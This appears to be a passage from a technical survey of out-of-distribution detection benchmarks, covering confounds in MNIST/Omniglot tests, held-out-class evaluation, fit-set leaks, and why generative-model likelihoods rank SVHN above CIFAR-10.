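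The first figure, for the softmax classifier, is no better than a classifier could score without rejecting anything. Suppose a classifier labels every digit correctly and spreads the Omniglot characters evenly over the ten digits. Half the images it assigns to each digit are then Omniglot characters, so F1 is 67% for every digit and zero for "unknown", and the average is 61%. The softmax classifier did no better even though confidence had ranked digits above Omniglot characters so reliably in the earlier papers. The same test uses MNIST digits on a noisy background as another "unknown" set, although the classifier was trained to recognize those digits.

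### Characters that look like digits

Korean, one of the alphabets in Omniglot, has a letter that is a plain circle and another that is a plain vertical stroke. Under the class-based definition, both are new classes to a digit classifier, because the person was drawing letters. But their shapes don't show this, and the same marks on a cheque would be a 0 and a 1. notMNIST has a similar problem, since a capital I in many fonts is a plain vertical bar.

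*Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) removed some Omniglot images that even a person would read as digits. This is sensible, but someone has to judge, for example, how round a circle must be to count as a zero. The paper's mixed dataset was 24% MNIST and 76% Omniglot. If the MNIST part was the usual 10,000 test digits, the paper removed at most about 5% of Omniglot.

Even a few OOD images that look like digits limit how well a detector should do. Suppose 2% of the OOD images are indistinguishable in shape from digits, and a detector separates the rest from digits perfectly by shape. It will rank a look-alike above a random digit half the time, so its AUROC will be 99%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of digits, it will also accept 95% of the look-alikes, so its FPR@95 will be 1.9%. A better result would mean that the detector was using something other than shape.

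The early-layer detector scored perfectly on Omniglot, with an AUROC of 100.0% and an FPR@95 of 0.0%. Early layers of a network respond to small features such as edges, which later layers combine into whole symbols. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a part to their network that reconstructs the input and another that scores how normal the input is, and trained the second part to separate clean digits from blurred, rotated and noisy ones. It also had an AUROC of 100% on Omniglot, compared with 95% for MSP on the same network, although its training included no letters. Either these tests contained practically no look-alikes, or the detectors rejected the look-alikes because of how the images had been made.

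There are several differences that a detector could use:

- **Stroke width.** Reducing an Omniglot image from 105 to 28 pixels makes every line 3.75 times thinner. A line 3 pixels wide becomes less than 1 pixel wide, thinner than most strokes in MNIST.
- **Size and position.** MNIST's makers scaled each digit to fit a box 20 pixels wide and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the image. Omniglot characters keep the size and position that the person gave them.
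- **Polarity.** MNIST files store ink as high values on a background of zeros, while Omniglot has dark strokes on white. Unless a researcher inverts one of the datasets, average brightness is enough to tell them apart.

Researchers can correct all of these by inverting, thickening, rescaling and centring the characters. They could then check the result by trying to separate the two datasets with a simple score, such as the amount of ink per image. Subtler differences may remain, because people wrote the MNIST digits on paper and drew the Omniglot characters on a computer.

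### Holding out a class

Another way to get new symbols is to take them from MNIST itself. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* also trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 as the OOD test set. All ten digits went through the same scanning, scaling and centring, so none of the differences listed above can help the detector.

The usual version of this test holds out one class at a time:

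1. Remove all training images of one class.
2. Train a classifier on the remaining classes.
3. Use the test images of the remaining classes as ID and those of the removed class as OOD.
4. Repeat the procedure for each class and average the results.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already held out groups of classes in text. MSP had an AUROC of 75% with 5 of 20 newsgroup subjects held out. It reached 92% on one collection of Reuters news stories with 2 of 8 subjects held out, and 95% on another with 12 of 52 held out. Holding out classes from the same dataset therefore doesn't always make a test hard, and the result depends on how much the held-out classes resemble the others.

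Ahmed and Courville recommended leave-one-class-out testing as the default for object recognition because they wanted detectors to respond to new objects and ignore changes such as a different camera. They ran it on CIFAR-10, STL-10, and five groups of 6 to 12 similar ImageNet classes, such as kinds of hound or fungus. They trained three classifiers for every held-out class.

They measured average precision, the estimate of AUPR used in the worked example above, with the held-out class as positive. They reasoned that unknown objects are usually rare in practice and that finding them matters most. For a dataset with ten equal-sized classes, the chance level is 10%.

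| Dataset | Classes | Chance level | MSP | ODIN | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% | 96.0% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 85.8% |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 77.2% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 68.4% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% | 88.2% |

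Relative to chance, MSP's 24% for hounds and 43% for fungi are similar. A random score would get 8% for hounds and 17% for fungi, so both results are between two and three times the chance level. Spiders were much harder, at 21% where chance is 17%. Even the 35% for CIFAR-10 is low in practical terms. If someone checked images from the most to the least suspicious, roughly two out of three images they saw before reaching a typical member of the held-out class would be ordinary.

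Results varied widely around these averages, depending on which class was held out. In CIFAR-10, MSP reached 49% with deer held out but only 14% with automobiles held out. The classifier was still trained on trucks, so it probably labeled many of the automobiles as trucks with high confidence. Ambulances scored 11%, barely above their chance level of 10%, and *Argiope aurantia*, a black and yellow garden spider, scored 13%, below its chance level of 17%.

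Hold-out tests can also show whether a change in training helps. Ahmed and Courville trained classifiers to predict how far an image had been rotated as well as what it showed, expecting this to teach them more about the shape of objects. On CIFAR-10, average precision in detecting the missing class rose from 34.9% to 40.2%, and classification accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.8%. The gains on the ImageNet groups were smaller, at most 1.7 points. A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at detecting a missing class. Hiding a random patch near the centre of each training image raised CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly, to 96.3%, but average precision was no better, at 34.4%.

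Holding out classes from the same dataset doesn't remove every unwanted clue. Ahmed and Courville point out that ringneck snakes are small, so photographs often show them in someone's hand, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector might reject a race car because of the track. They recommend holding out many classes in turn, so that the result doesn't depend on a few such clues. Low-level clues, at least, seem to be weak in CIFAR-10. A simple model of pixel colours does well on several tests that use a second dataset, but its average precision on the hold-outs was only 11%, where chance is 10%.

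The method also requires training more classifiers than using a second dataset does. CIFAR-10 requires ten, and ImageNet-1K would require a thousand unless researchers held out classes in groups. None of these classifiers would be deployed, because each lacks a class that the final version would include.

### Trained classes in the fit set

A held-out class must be missing from both the classifier's training data and the fit set, the images whose features a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score uses as its reference. The easiest shortcut, calling a trained class OOD without retraining the classifier, therefore makes the test invalid. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test that met neither condition.

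The test used Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents sorted into types such as memos, forms and résumés. Memos served as the OOD class, although the model had learned to recognise them and the fit set contained them. Balachandran was testing a detector that switches off parts of the network, records how the model's features change, and computes a Mahalanobis score from the changes. Its AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance. Balachandran then retrained the model without memos. The table gives averages over five training runs.

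| Method | AUROC, memos in training | AUROC, memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under examination | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis score on ordinary features | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour score on ordinary features | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Supervised separation | 100.0% | 98.5% |

Replacing memos with advertisements, which the original model had never been trained on, raised the detector's AUROC to 93.6%, almost the same effect as retraining. Its low score on memos had therefore come from the choice of OOD class.

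The last row of the table is the basis of a diagnostic for leaks, where a supposedly unseen class was in the classifier's training data. Supervised separation fits a linear rule to features labelled "ID" or "OOD" and tests it on held-back features. It can't serve as a real detector, because it needs examples of the OOD class, but it shows whether the features distinguish ID from OOD. A classifier learns to separate its training classes, so a linear rule can pick out a trained class almost perfectly. Unsupervised scores, however, measure distance from the fit set, and a trained class lies inside it. Balachandran suspects a leak when supervised AUROC is at least 95% and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores is below 65%.

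A hard new class should usually fail the first condition. When Balachandran held out a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware from a text classifier, the unsupervised scores were close to chance, between 51% and 60%, but even supervised separation reached only 88%.

Balachandran tested the diagnostic on four image classifiers, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. The diagnostic flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and 1 of 32 clean tests. Each leak had a matching clean test with the same network and OOD class, which differed only in removing that class from the fit set. For one CIFAR-10 network with automobiles as the OOD class, removing them from the fit set raised the better unsupervised score from 25% to 99%. This comparison isolates the effect of the fit set, but it doesn't measure how well the scores detect a new class, since the network had still learned to recognise automobiles.

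The 20 leaks also help to explain the 32.6%. The better unsupervised score averaged 51% across them, about what we should expect if a leaked class is just more training data. Classes near the centre of the fit set score below 50%, and those near its edge score above 50%. Both leaks that the diagnostic missed involved CIFAR-10's cats, with scores of 76% and 78%. Because a leak does not always push AUROC below chance, an unremarkable score doesn't prove that a test is sound.

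Balachandran then applied the diagnostic to 24 standard pairs of training and OOD datasets, such as CIFAR-10 with SVHN. It flagged one, a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD test set, where supervised separation was 95.3% and the better unsupervised score was 63.5%. This was a false alarm, because the classifier's training and fit set contained no CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets are so similar that unsupervised scores do badly even without a leak. The audit is better evidence about false alarms than about leaks, because a test that takes its OOD images from a second dataset doesn't normally put them in the fit set.

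The diagnostic does not detect every kind of contamination. It did not flag STL-10 as an OOD test set for CIFAR-10, even though the two share classes. Supervised separation was 100.0% for this pair, so the features clearly distinguished the two image sources even where the objects were the same. The diagnostic was developed because of the memo leak, but when Balachandran applied it to the document model's ordinary features, it flagged the memos in only two of five runs. If the list of training classes is available, checking it is simpler and more reliable.

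### Scores that invert without a leak

AUROC can also fall below 50% even when the held-out class is missing from training. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class in turn from three ten-class datasets: FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. They fitted three standard anomaly scores, rather than classifiers, to unlabelled images of the other nine classes, using either raw pixels or features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

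The scores inverted when the held-out class fell among the other nine. Those nine classes vary widely in background, pose and lighting, so images of the held-out class can lie in a crowded part of their distribution, while unusual images of known classes lie at its edge and look more anomalous.

Ascárate and colleagues measured this overlap by finding each image's nearest neighbours and calculating the share that belonged to a different class. They call the average share "neighbourhood leakage", which is unrelated to training images leaking into a test. With ten classes of equal size, neighbourhood leakage would be about 90% if an image's position had no relation to its class. The table compares it with the share of tests in which AUROC fell below 50%.

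| Dataset | Neighbours from another class, pixels | Inverted tests, pixels | Neighbours from another class, autoencoder | Inverted tests, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 24% | 3% | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 43% | 79% | 50% |
| Imagenette | 78% | 43% | 84% | 50% |

Reversing the score would not solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, it would correct the inverted classes but worsen about as many others, and in practice nobody knows which kind of unknown image will arrive. An average AUROC near 50% can also hide the problem by combining classes far above chance with classes far below it. Ascárate and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap and how often the direction changes alongside the AUROC.

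Their measure of overlap only roughly predicts how many tests are inverted. FashionMNIST has nearly the same overlap in both columns, but 3% of its tests are inverted with pixels and 23% with the autoencoder. The measure also detects a different fault from the one Balachandran's diagnostic detects. When Balachandran adapted the measure to the 52 tests with known leaks and clean controls, it did no better than chance at distinguishing the leaks from the controls, because the leaked classes formed separate clusters within the fit set.

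The inversions may be less common with classifier-based detectors, whose features are trained to separate classes. In Ahmed and Courville's CIFAR-10 experiments, MSP's average precision was above chance for all ten held-out classes, though by only four points for automobiles.

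## SVHN and the failure of image likelihood as a novelty score

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is a dataset of colour images of digits, cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. Netzer and colleagues released it in 2011 for research on reading digits in natural scenes. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels and has a digit in the middle, often with part of a neighbouring digit beside it. The dataset has ten classes, 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images.

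SVHN became the standard out-of-distribution test set for CIFAR-10 largely because the two datasets are easy to use together. Both consist of 32 × 32 colour images, so a network built for one accepts the other without resizing, which added artefacts that spoiled some other test sets. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, and SVHN shows digits, so they share no classes. Telling a frog from a house number also seems a minimal requirement for a detector. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) notes that interest in the pair grew after *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that a whole family of models could not make this distinction.

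### Likelihood as a score

Most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier, but a generative model can be trained without labels. Training fits a probability density p(x) over whole images, making the density high on the training images. Researchers call an image's density its likelihood. The density must integrate to 1 over all possible images, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere. Images unlike the training data should therefore get a low likelihood, which makes s(x) = log p(x) a natural score. Christopher Bishop suggested this use in 1994.

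Papers usually convert the likelihood to bits per dimension:

b(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of values in the image, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for both datasets. b(x) is roughly the number of bits per value a compression program would need if it used the model's probabilities. A lower b(x) means a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues concentrated on Glow, a kind of normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible function f that turns an image into a set of numbers z that should look like Gaussian noise. Its likelihood has two terms:

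log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

A flow computes an image's likelihood from the density of the noise it maps the image to and a volume term, which measures how much the flow stretches the space around the image. The table gives average bits per dimension for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
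| SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to the SVHN images than to the CIFAR-10 images, including the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test set was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical SVHN image had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

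In the reverse pairing, a Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, as expected, though the paper shows this only as a histogram. That model, trained on 73,257 house-number images, encoded SVHN's test images at 2.057 bits per dimension. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed only a third of a bit more per dimension for the same images, although its training data contained no house numbers.

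Histograms showed that almost the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few outliers could not explain its higher likelihoods. SVHN's likelihoods were higher throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing. PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder gave the same result. The problem also appeared with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST's clothing images needed 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing images and 1.833 for MNIST digits.

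The volume term alone does not explain why SVHN gets a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. It seemed responsible at first because SVHN scored much higher than CIFAR-10 on that term and slightly lower on the other. But SVHN still had the higher likelihood when the researchers trained a constant-volume Glow, which stretches space equally for every image.

### The argument from pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation is that SVHN's pixel values vary less than CIFAR-10's around roughly the same mean. To derive it, they approximate log p with a second-order Taylor expansion around a point x₀. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of the other dataset. If both have x₀ as their mean, the first-order terms cancel and

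E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_Q − Σ_P)}

H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Near a peak of the density, log p curves downwards, so H is negative and the dataset with less variance gets the higher average likelihood.

An image with a single pixel is enough to see this. Suppose its value has mean 0 and variance 4 in the training data. A Gaussian model learns log p(x) = −x²/8 plus a constant, with a second derivative of −1/4. For other data with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula gives

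½ × (−1/4) × (1 − 4) = 0.375

The unfamiliar data get the higher score. A direct calculation agrees, since −x²/8 averages −0.5 over the training data and −0.125 over the new data. Now train on the narrow data instead. The second derivative becomes −1, and the wide data score lower by 1.5:

½ × (−1) × (4 − 1) = −1.5

So the toy model reproduces the asymmetry between the two pairings. Log-likelihoods add up over independent values, so the small lead of 0.375 per value would grow to 1,152 over 3,072 values.

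For the constant-volume Glow, the formula becomes

E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The three coefficients are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, added up over all 1,024 pixels. In the first channel, for example, the variance is 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6 for SVHN. The α values depend on the weights of the flow, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise. Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the flow has learned. That would explain why neither longer training nor an ensemble helped. The formula doesn't predict the size of the gap, because it doesn't specify the α values.

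If the argument is right, pulling every pixel towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance of images, should also raise their likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and likelihood rose for both. ImageNet has more variance than either CIFAR dataset or SVHN, and, as expected, a Glow model trained on ImageNet gave all three a higher likelihood than ImageNet itself, with SVHN's the highest.

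However, these assumptions are generous. The two datasets' means differ by up to almost 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some pixels. A difference that large, once squared, would outweigh the gap in variance at that pixel, so the argument holds only if the means differ by much less at most pixels. The calculation for SVHN also ignores all correlations between pixels, which matters more.

### Image complexity

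In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed that simple images get high likelihoods regardless of what they show. They trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and ran it on a dozen datasets. The table gives some of the average log-likelihoods per dimension, where values closer to zero mean higher likelihood.

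| Dataset | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Constant colour | −0.25 |
| Omniglot | −0.43 |
| MNIST | −0.55 |
| SVHN | −1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, test | −2.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −2.51 |
| Random noise | −8.22 |

The two synthetic datasets are a good test of the variance argument. Each constant image has one random colour everywhere, while each noise image has a new random value at every position. Every pixel value from 0 to 255 is equally common in both datasets, so they have the same means and variances, yet they sit at opposite ends of the table. Their variance is about 85 per channel in the units used above, which is more than CIFAR-10's, so the variance calculation would give both a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. That is correct for noise but not for constant colour. Serrà and colleagues did not use constant-volume flows, so this isn't a strict refutation, but it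 does suggest that correlations between neighbouring pixels mostly determine the likelihood.

Their own controlled experiment is less decisive. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks and found that likelihood rose with block size. Averaging makes an image simpler, but it also reduces the variance of its pixels, so both explanations predict the result.

To measure complexity, Serrà and colleagues compressed each image without loss and divided the length of the result by the number of values, which gives L(x), also in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between L(x) and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Their remedy is to subtract the complexity. With the sign arranged so that a higher score means more in-distribution, it is

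s(x) = L(x) − b(x)

This score is the number of bits per value that the trained model saves compared with a general-purpose compressor. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image takes 3.4 bits per value under the model and 4.2 with the compressor, while an SVHN image takes 2.4 and 2.6. The SVHN image is more likely under the model, but the model saves only 0.2 bits per value on it, compared with 0.8 on the CIFAR-10 image. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that encodes an image in n bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

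On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the correction raised AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% with Glow and from 8.3% to 92.9% with PixelCNN++. The score has no adjustable constants, but it depends on the choice of compressor. The 95.0% came from FLIF, a modern format. The paper's comparison of compressors lists 97.4% for JPEG2000 and 78.7% for PNG, but two other tables attribute the 95.0% to PNG, so the labels can't all be right. A smaller Glow reached 76.5%, so model size matters too.

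In the paper's appendix, compressed length alone, with no generative model, had an AUROC of 7.7% when longer files counted as more suspicious. Treating shorter files as more suspicious instead gives 92.3%. Rejecting images with small file sizes would therefore work about as well on this pair as the corrected PixelCNN++, and it requires learning nothing about CIFAR-10.

File size does not help detect CIFAR-100 images as OOD, with an AUROC of 48.3%. The corrected score reached 73.6% with Glow and 53.5% with PixelCNN++. The Glow result overstates the method's performance, because Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the ID set. When they treated CIFAR-10's test images as the OOD set, the corrected Glow score reached 61.8%, where 50% would be ideal. Some of its success on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from distinguishing training images from new ones.

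### Background statistics

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at a similar correction while trying to recognise unknown bacteria from fragments of DNA. They noticed that a fragment's likelihood depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, a broad statistic that does little to identify the species. They suspected that images had an equivalent. In FashionMNIST and MNIST, it was the share of black background pixels, which had a correlation of 0.85 with log-likelihood.

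Their model splits an image into a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and assumes that the two are independent:

p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S)

If the background covers most of the image, p(x_B) dominates the likelihood. To cancel it, they train a second model p₀ on copies of the training images in which they have replaced a random fraction of the pixel values. The damage is meant to destroy the objects and leave the general statistics intact. The score is

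s(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models describe backgrounds equally well, only the semantic part of the likelihood ratio remains, so the ratio should depend on pixels belonging to the object. Pixel-by-pixel maps for clothes and digits show this. AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The researchers chose the fraction of damaged pixels using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as stand-in OOD data, so they did not tune it on SVHN.

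The idea of a background fits a digit on black better than it fits a photograph. In SVHN, the digit can be as plain as the wall around it. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection* makes the more practical objection that the method requires a second model and that both models have to capture the background equally well.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested the ratio's stability by changing the brightness of the SVHN images. A version that used blurred images for the background model had an AUROC of 94.7% at normal brightness, 99.5% at a fifth of it and 31.2% at 1.8 times. Brightness doesn't change which digits an image shows, so a score that had isolated the semantic part should have hardly changed. The version with random perturbations, apparently the closest to Ren and colleagues' original, reached only 5.0% at normal brightness,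 compared with their 93.1%.

### Local pixel correlations

These accounts identify properties that accompany high likelihood, but they don't explain the mechanism by which a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for that mechanism inside the network.

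Flows such as Glow and the earlier RealNVP consist of coupling layers. In a typical layer, the pixels divide like the squares of a chessboard. The layer leaves the "white" pixels alone and uses them to transform the "black" ones:

y = (x_black + t) · exp(s)

Small neural networks compute the shift t and the scale s from the white pixels. The layer contributes the sum of its s values to the volume term, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies y, and the Gaussian at the end of the flow penalises large values. The layer can use a large s without a large penalty only if x_black + t is already close to zero, so −t must predict the black pixels well.

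Predicting a pixel from its neighbours doesn't require recognising what the picture shows. If a layer can predict pixels to within 2 brightness levels instead of 8, it can magnify the remaining error four times as much, which adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits of log-likelihood per pixel. Large patches of one colour make prediction easy, and images of house numbers have more of them than photographs of animals do. On this account, simple images and plain backgrounds both get high likelihoods because their pixels are easy to predict.

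Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism when they replaced the chessboard with a mask that hid half the image at a time. A RealNVP trained only on clothing could then reproduce the hidden half of an MNIST digit almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and later layers decoded it.

If these mechanisms are responsible, blocking them should improve detection. The researchers narrowed the networks that compute s and t so that they could not copy pixels. With a narrow enough bottleneck, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. With a flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the gap narrowed, but SVHN images still received slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images. So these mechanisms account for part of the effect on natural images, but perhaps not all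 of it.

Coupling layers can't fully explain the failure, since PixelCNN has none and fails in the same way. But PixelCNN does predict each pixel from earlier ones, so easily guessed pixels would raise its likelihood too. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias for rectified flows, a more recent kind of image generator, and cites earlier work that found it in diffusion models.

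Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that a high likelihood on the training images guarantees nothing about the likelihood of other images. Given any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, they construct another density that is identical on every training image and arbitrarily high on the OOD images. This is possible because a finite set of points has no volume, so raising the density around them can take arbitrarily little probability from elsewhere. The likelihood a model assigns to unfamiliar images therefore depends on its design. RealNVP's design does not prevent it from separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, since a RealNVP trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN did separate them.

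They then trained a flow on features from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, instead of on pixels. After training on the features of CIFAR-10 images, the flow assigned SVHN a lower likelihood on average, with an AUROC of 73%. This is better than chance but worse than rejecting images with small file sizes.

### Before and after

The table collects AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

| Method | Model | Raw likelihood | After the change |
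|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio (Ren and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| Compression correction (Serrà and colleagues) | Glow | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| Compression correction (Serrà and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Rejecting unusually high and low likelihoods (Serrà and colleagues) | Glow | 8.3% | 84.5% |
| Rejecting small files (Serrà and colleagues) | None | – | 92.3% |
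| Flow on classifier features (Kirichenko and colleagues) | RealNVP | – | 73% |

A score of 8% or 9% is far from chance, so likelihood does distinguish the two datasets, but it ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the score would fix this pair but fail on others, such as random noise, which low likelihood already detects perfectly. Rejecting images with either unusually high or unusually low likelihood reached 84.5%, but the same rule fell to 45.8% on CelebA.

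One proposed fix gave contradictory results. Choi and colleagues trained several generative models and subtracted the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean, expecting the log-likelihoods to vary more across models for unfamiliar images. Serrà and colleagues quote an AUROC of 100.0% for this method on SVHN, but Ren and colleagues got 14.6% with five PixelCNN++ models.

Multiscale score matching uses estimates of the likelihood's gradient at several noise levels instead of the likelihood itself. It reached an AUROC of 95.5% and an FPR@95 of 11.4%. This matches the best corrected likelihoods, but the method still accepts about one in nine house-number images as in-distribution.

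### Classifiers and simple image statistics

Classifiers had this problem to a lesser degree. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 91.0% using MSP, and averaging the predictions of 20 classifiers raised this to 94.6%. The corrections brought generative models to about the level of the simplest classifier baseline, without using labels.

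Using file size as the novelty score gives 92.3%, slightly better than MSP. The figures come from different experiments, and a gap of one point means little. But since a compression program gets about the same result, a classifier's score of about 90% on this pair isn't by itself evidence that the classifier recognises unfamiliar objects.

Ahmed and Courville made a similar point about the other datasets commonly used as OOD test sets for CIFAR-10. In an appendix, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood as the score. This model does not represent shape. The table shows its average precision on five popular OOD test sets, including iSUN, another collection of scenes.

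| OOD test set | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN | 99.2% |

Except on cropped LSUN, these results rival those of methods published at the time. But the same model was barely above chance on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, so it must be detecting something other than the novelty of the classes in the other datasets.

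The exception fits what happened with SVHN. Ahmed and Courville found that the cropped LSUN images were mostly patches of uniform colour and texture. They suspected that these lie inside CIFAR-10's distribution in the way Nalisnick and colleagues had described, with a similar mean and less variance, so their likelihood scores look normal. Scoring images by edge strength instead gave an average precision of about 87.5%. They didn't test SVHN, but the mixture would probably fail on it for the same reason, and a measure of edges would probably do well.

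### Whether the pair still separates good detectors

By 2022, the pair was no longer informative for comparing the strongest detectors. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 detectors, seven of which had an AUROC between 98.9% and 99.8%. That 0.9-point spread is smaller than the 1.1-point uncertainty Ren and colleagues reported for MSP over ten trainings of the same classifier, although scores close to 100% have less room to vary.

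To find differences between the detectors, Yoon and colleagues varied the SVHN images and searched for the versions that each detector scored as most like CIFAR-10. One search rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared an image, and another changed its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third searched the outputs of an image generator trained on SVHN. The table shows AUROC for four of the seven detectors. ATOM trains a classifier on hard outliers, and CSI combines several scores on features learned without labels.

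| Detector | Original SVHN | Changed geometry | Changed colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

These detectors differ by half a point on the original images and by more than 70 points on the generated ones. The searches look for the worst case, so the lower figures don't estimate how a detector would do on an ordinary new batch of house numbers. But changing a digit's colours was enough to erase the Mahalanobis score's separation between digits and in-distribution images, even though it doesn't make the digit any more like a frog or another in-distribution class.

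The Mahalanobis score's 99.3% comes from the fuller version described earlier, which sets some parameters using validation images from the OOD dataset. Ren and colleagues' basic version, which used no SVHN images for tuning, averaged 72.8%.

Current benchmarks keep SVHN in the far-OOD groups for both CIFAR datasets, where it is easy to overlook. Lee and Kang's main CIFAR-100 results, from 2026, include it only in an average over all the OOD test sets. In those results, a linear rule on the classifier's features averages 94.5% when its fitting data include the dataset under test and 74.7% when they don't, so a high figure for SVHN means little if the developers fitted the score on SVHN. Ahmed and Courville reject pairs like CIFAR and SVHN as benchmarks for practical use, but still see some value in them for diagnosing odd behaviour like that of the generative models.

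## Textures: test images with a pattern and no main object

Textures, formally the Describable Textures Dataset, is a collection of 5,640 photographs of patterned surfaces. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues introduced it in *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) to study how a computer could describe a surface in words. They took the photographs from the web and labelled them with 47 English adjectives, such as "striped", "bubbly" and "cobwebbed", with 120 images per adjective. The adjectives describe the surface without saying what it belongs to, and they can overlap, since marble may be both veined and cracked.

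The textures fill the whole image. According to *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015), this lets researchers study how to describe a texture without first locating it in the image. It also made the dataset attractive as an OOD test set, because an object classifier should find no object to identify in a close-up of a weave or a cracked glaze. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *ViM* that a texture image may contain patches like those in ImageNet photographs, but counts as OOD because it doesn't show a whole object.

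Some images in Textures do have a main subject. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), which collected longer descriptions of the images, dropped the "freckled" and "potholed" categories because they mostly showed human faces and roads. These images are still OOD for ImageNet-1K, which has no class for either. Other images in Textures show ImageNet classes, which makes them faulty as OOD images.

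### Texture as a misleading clue

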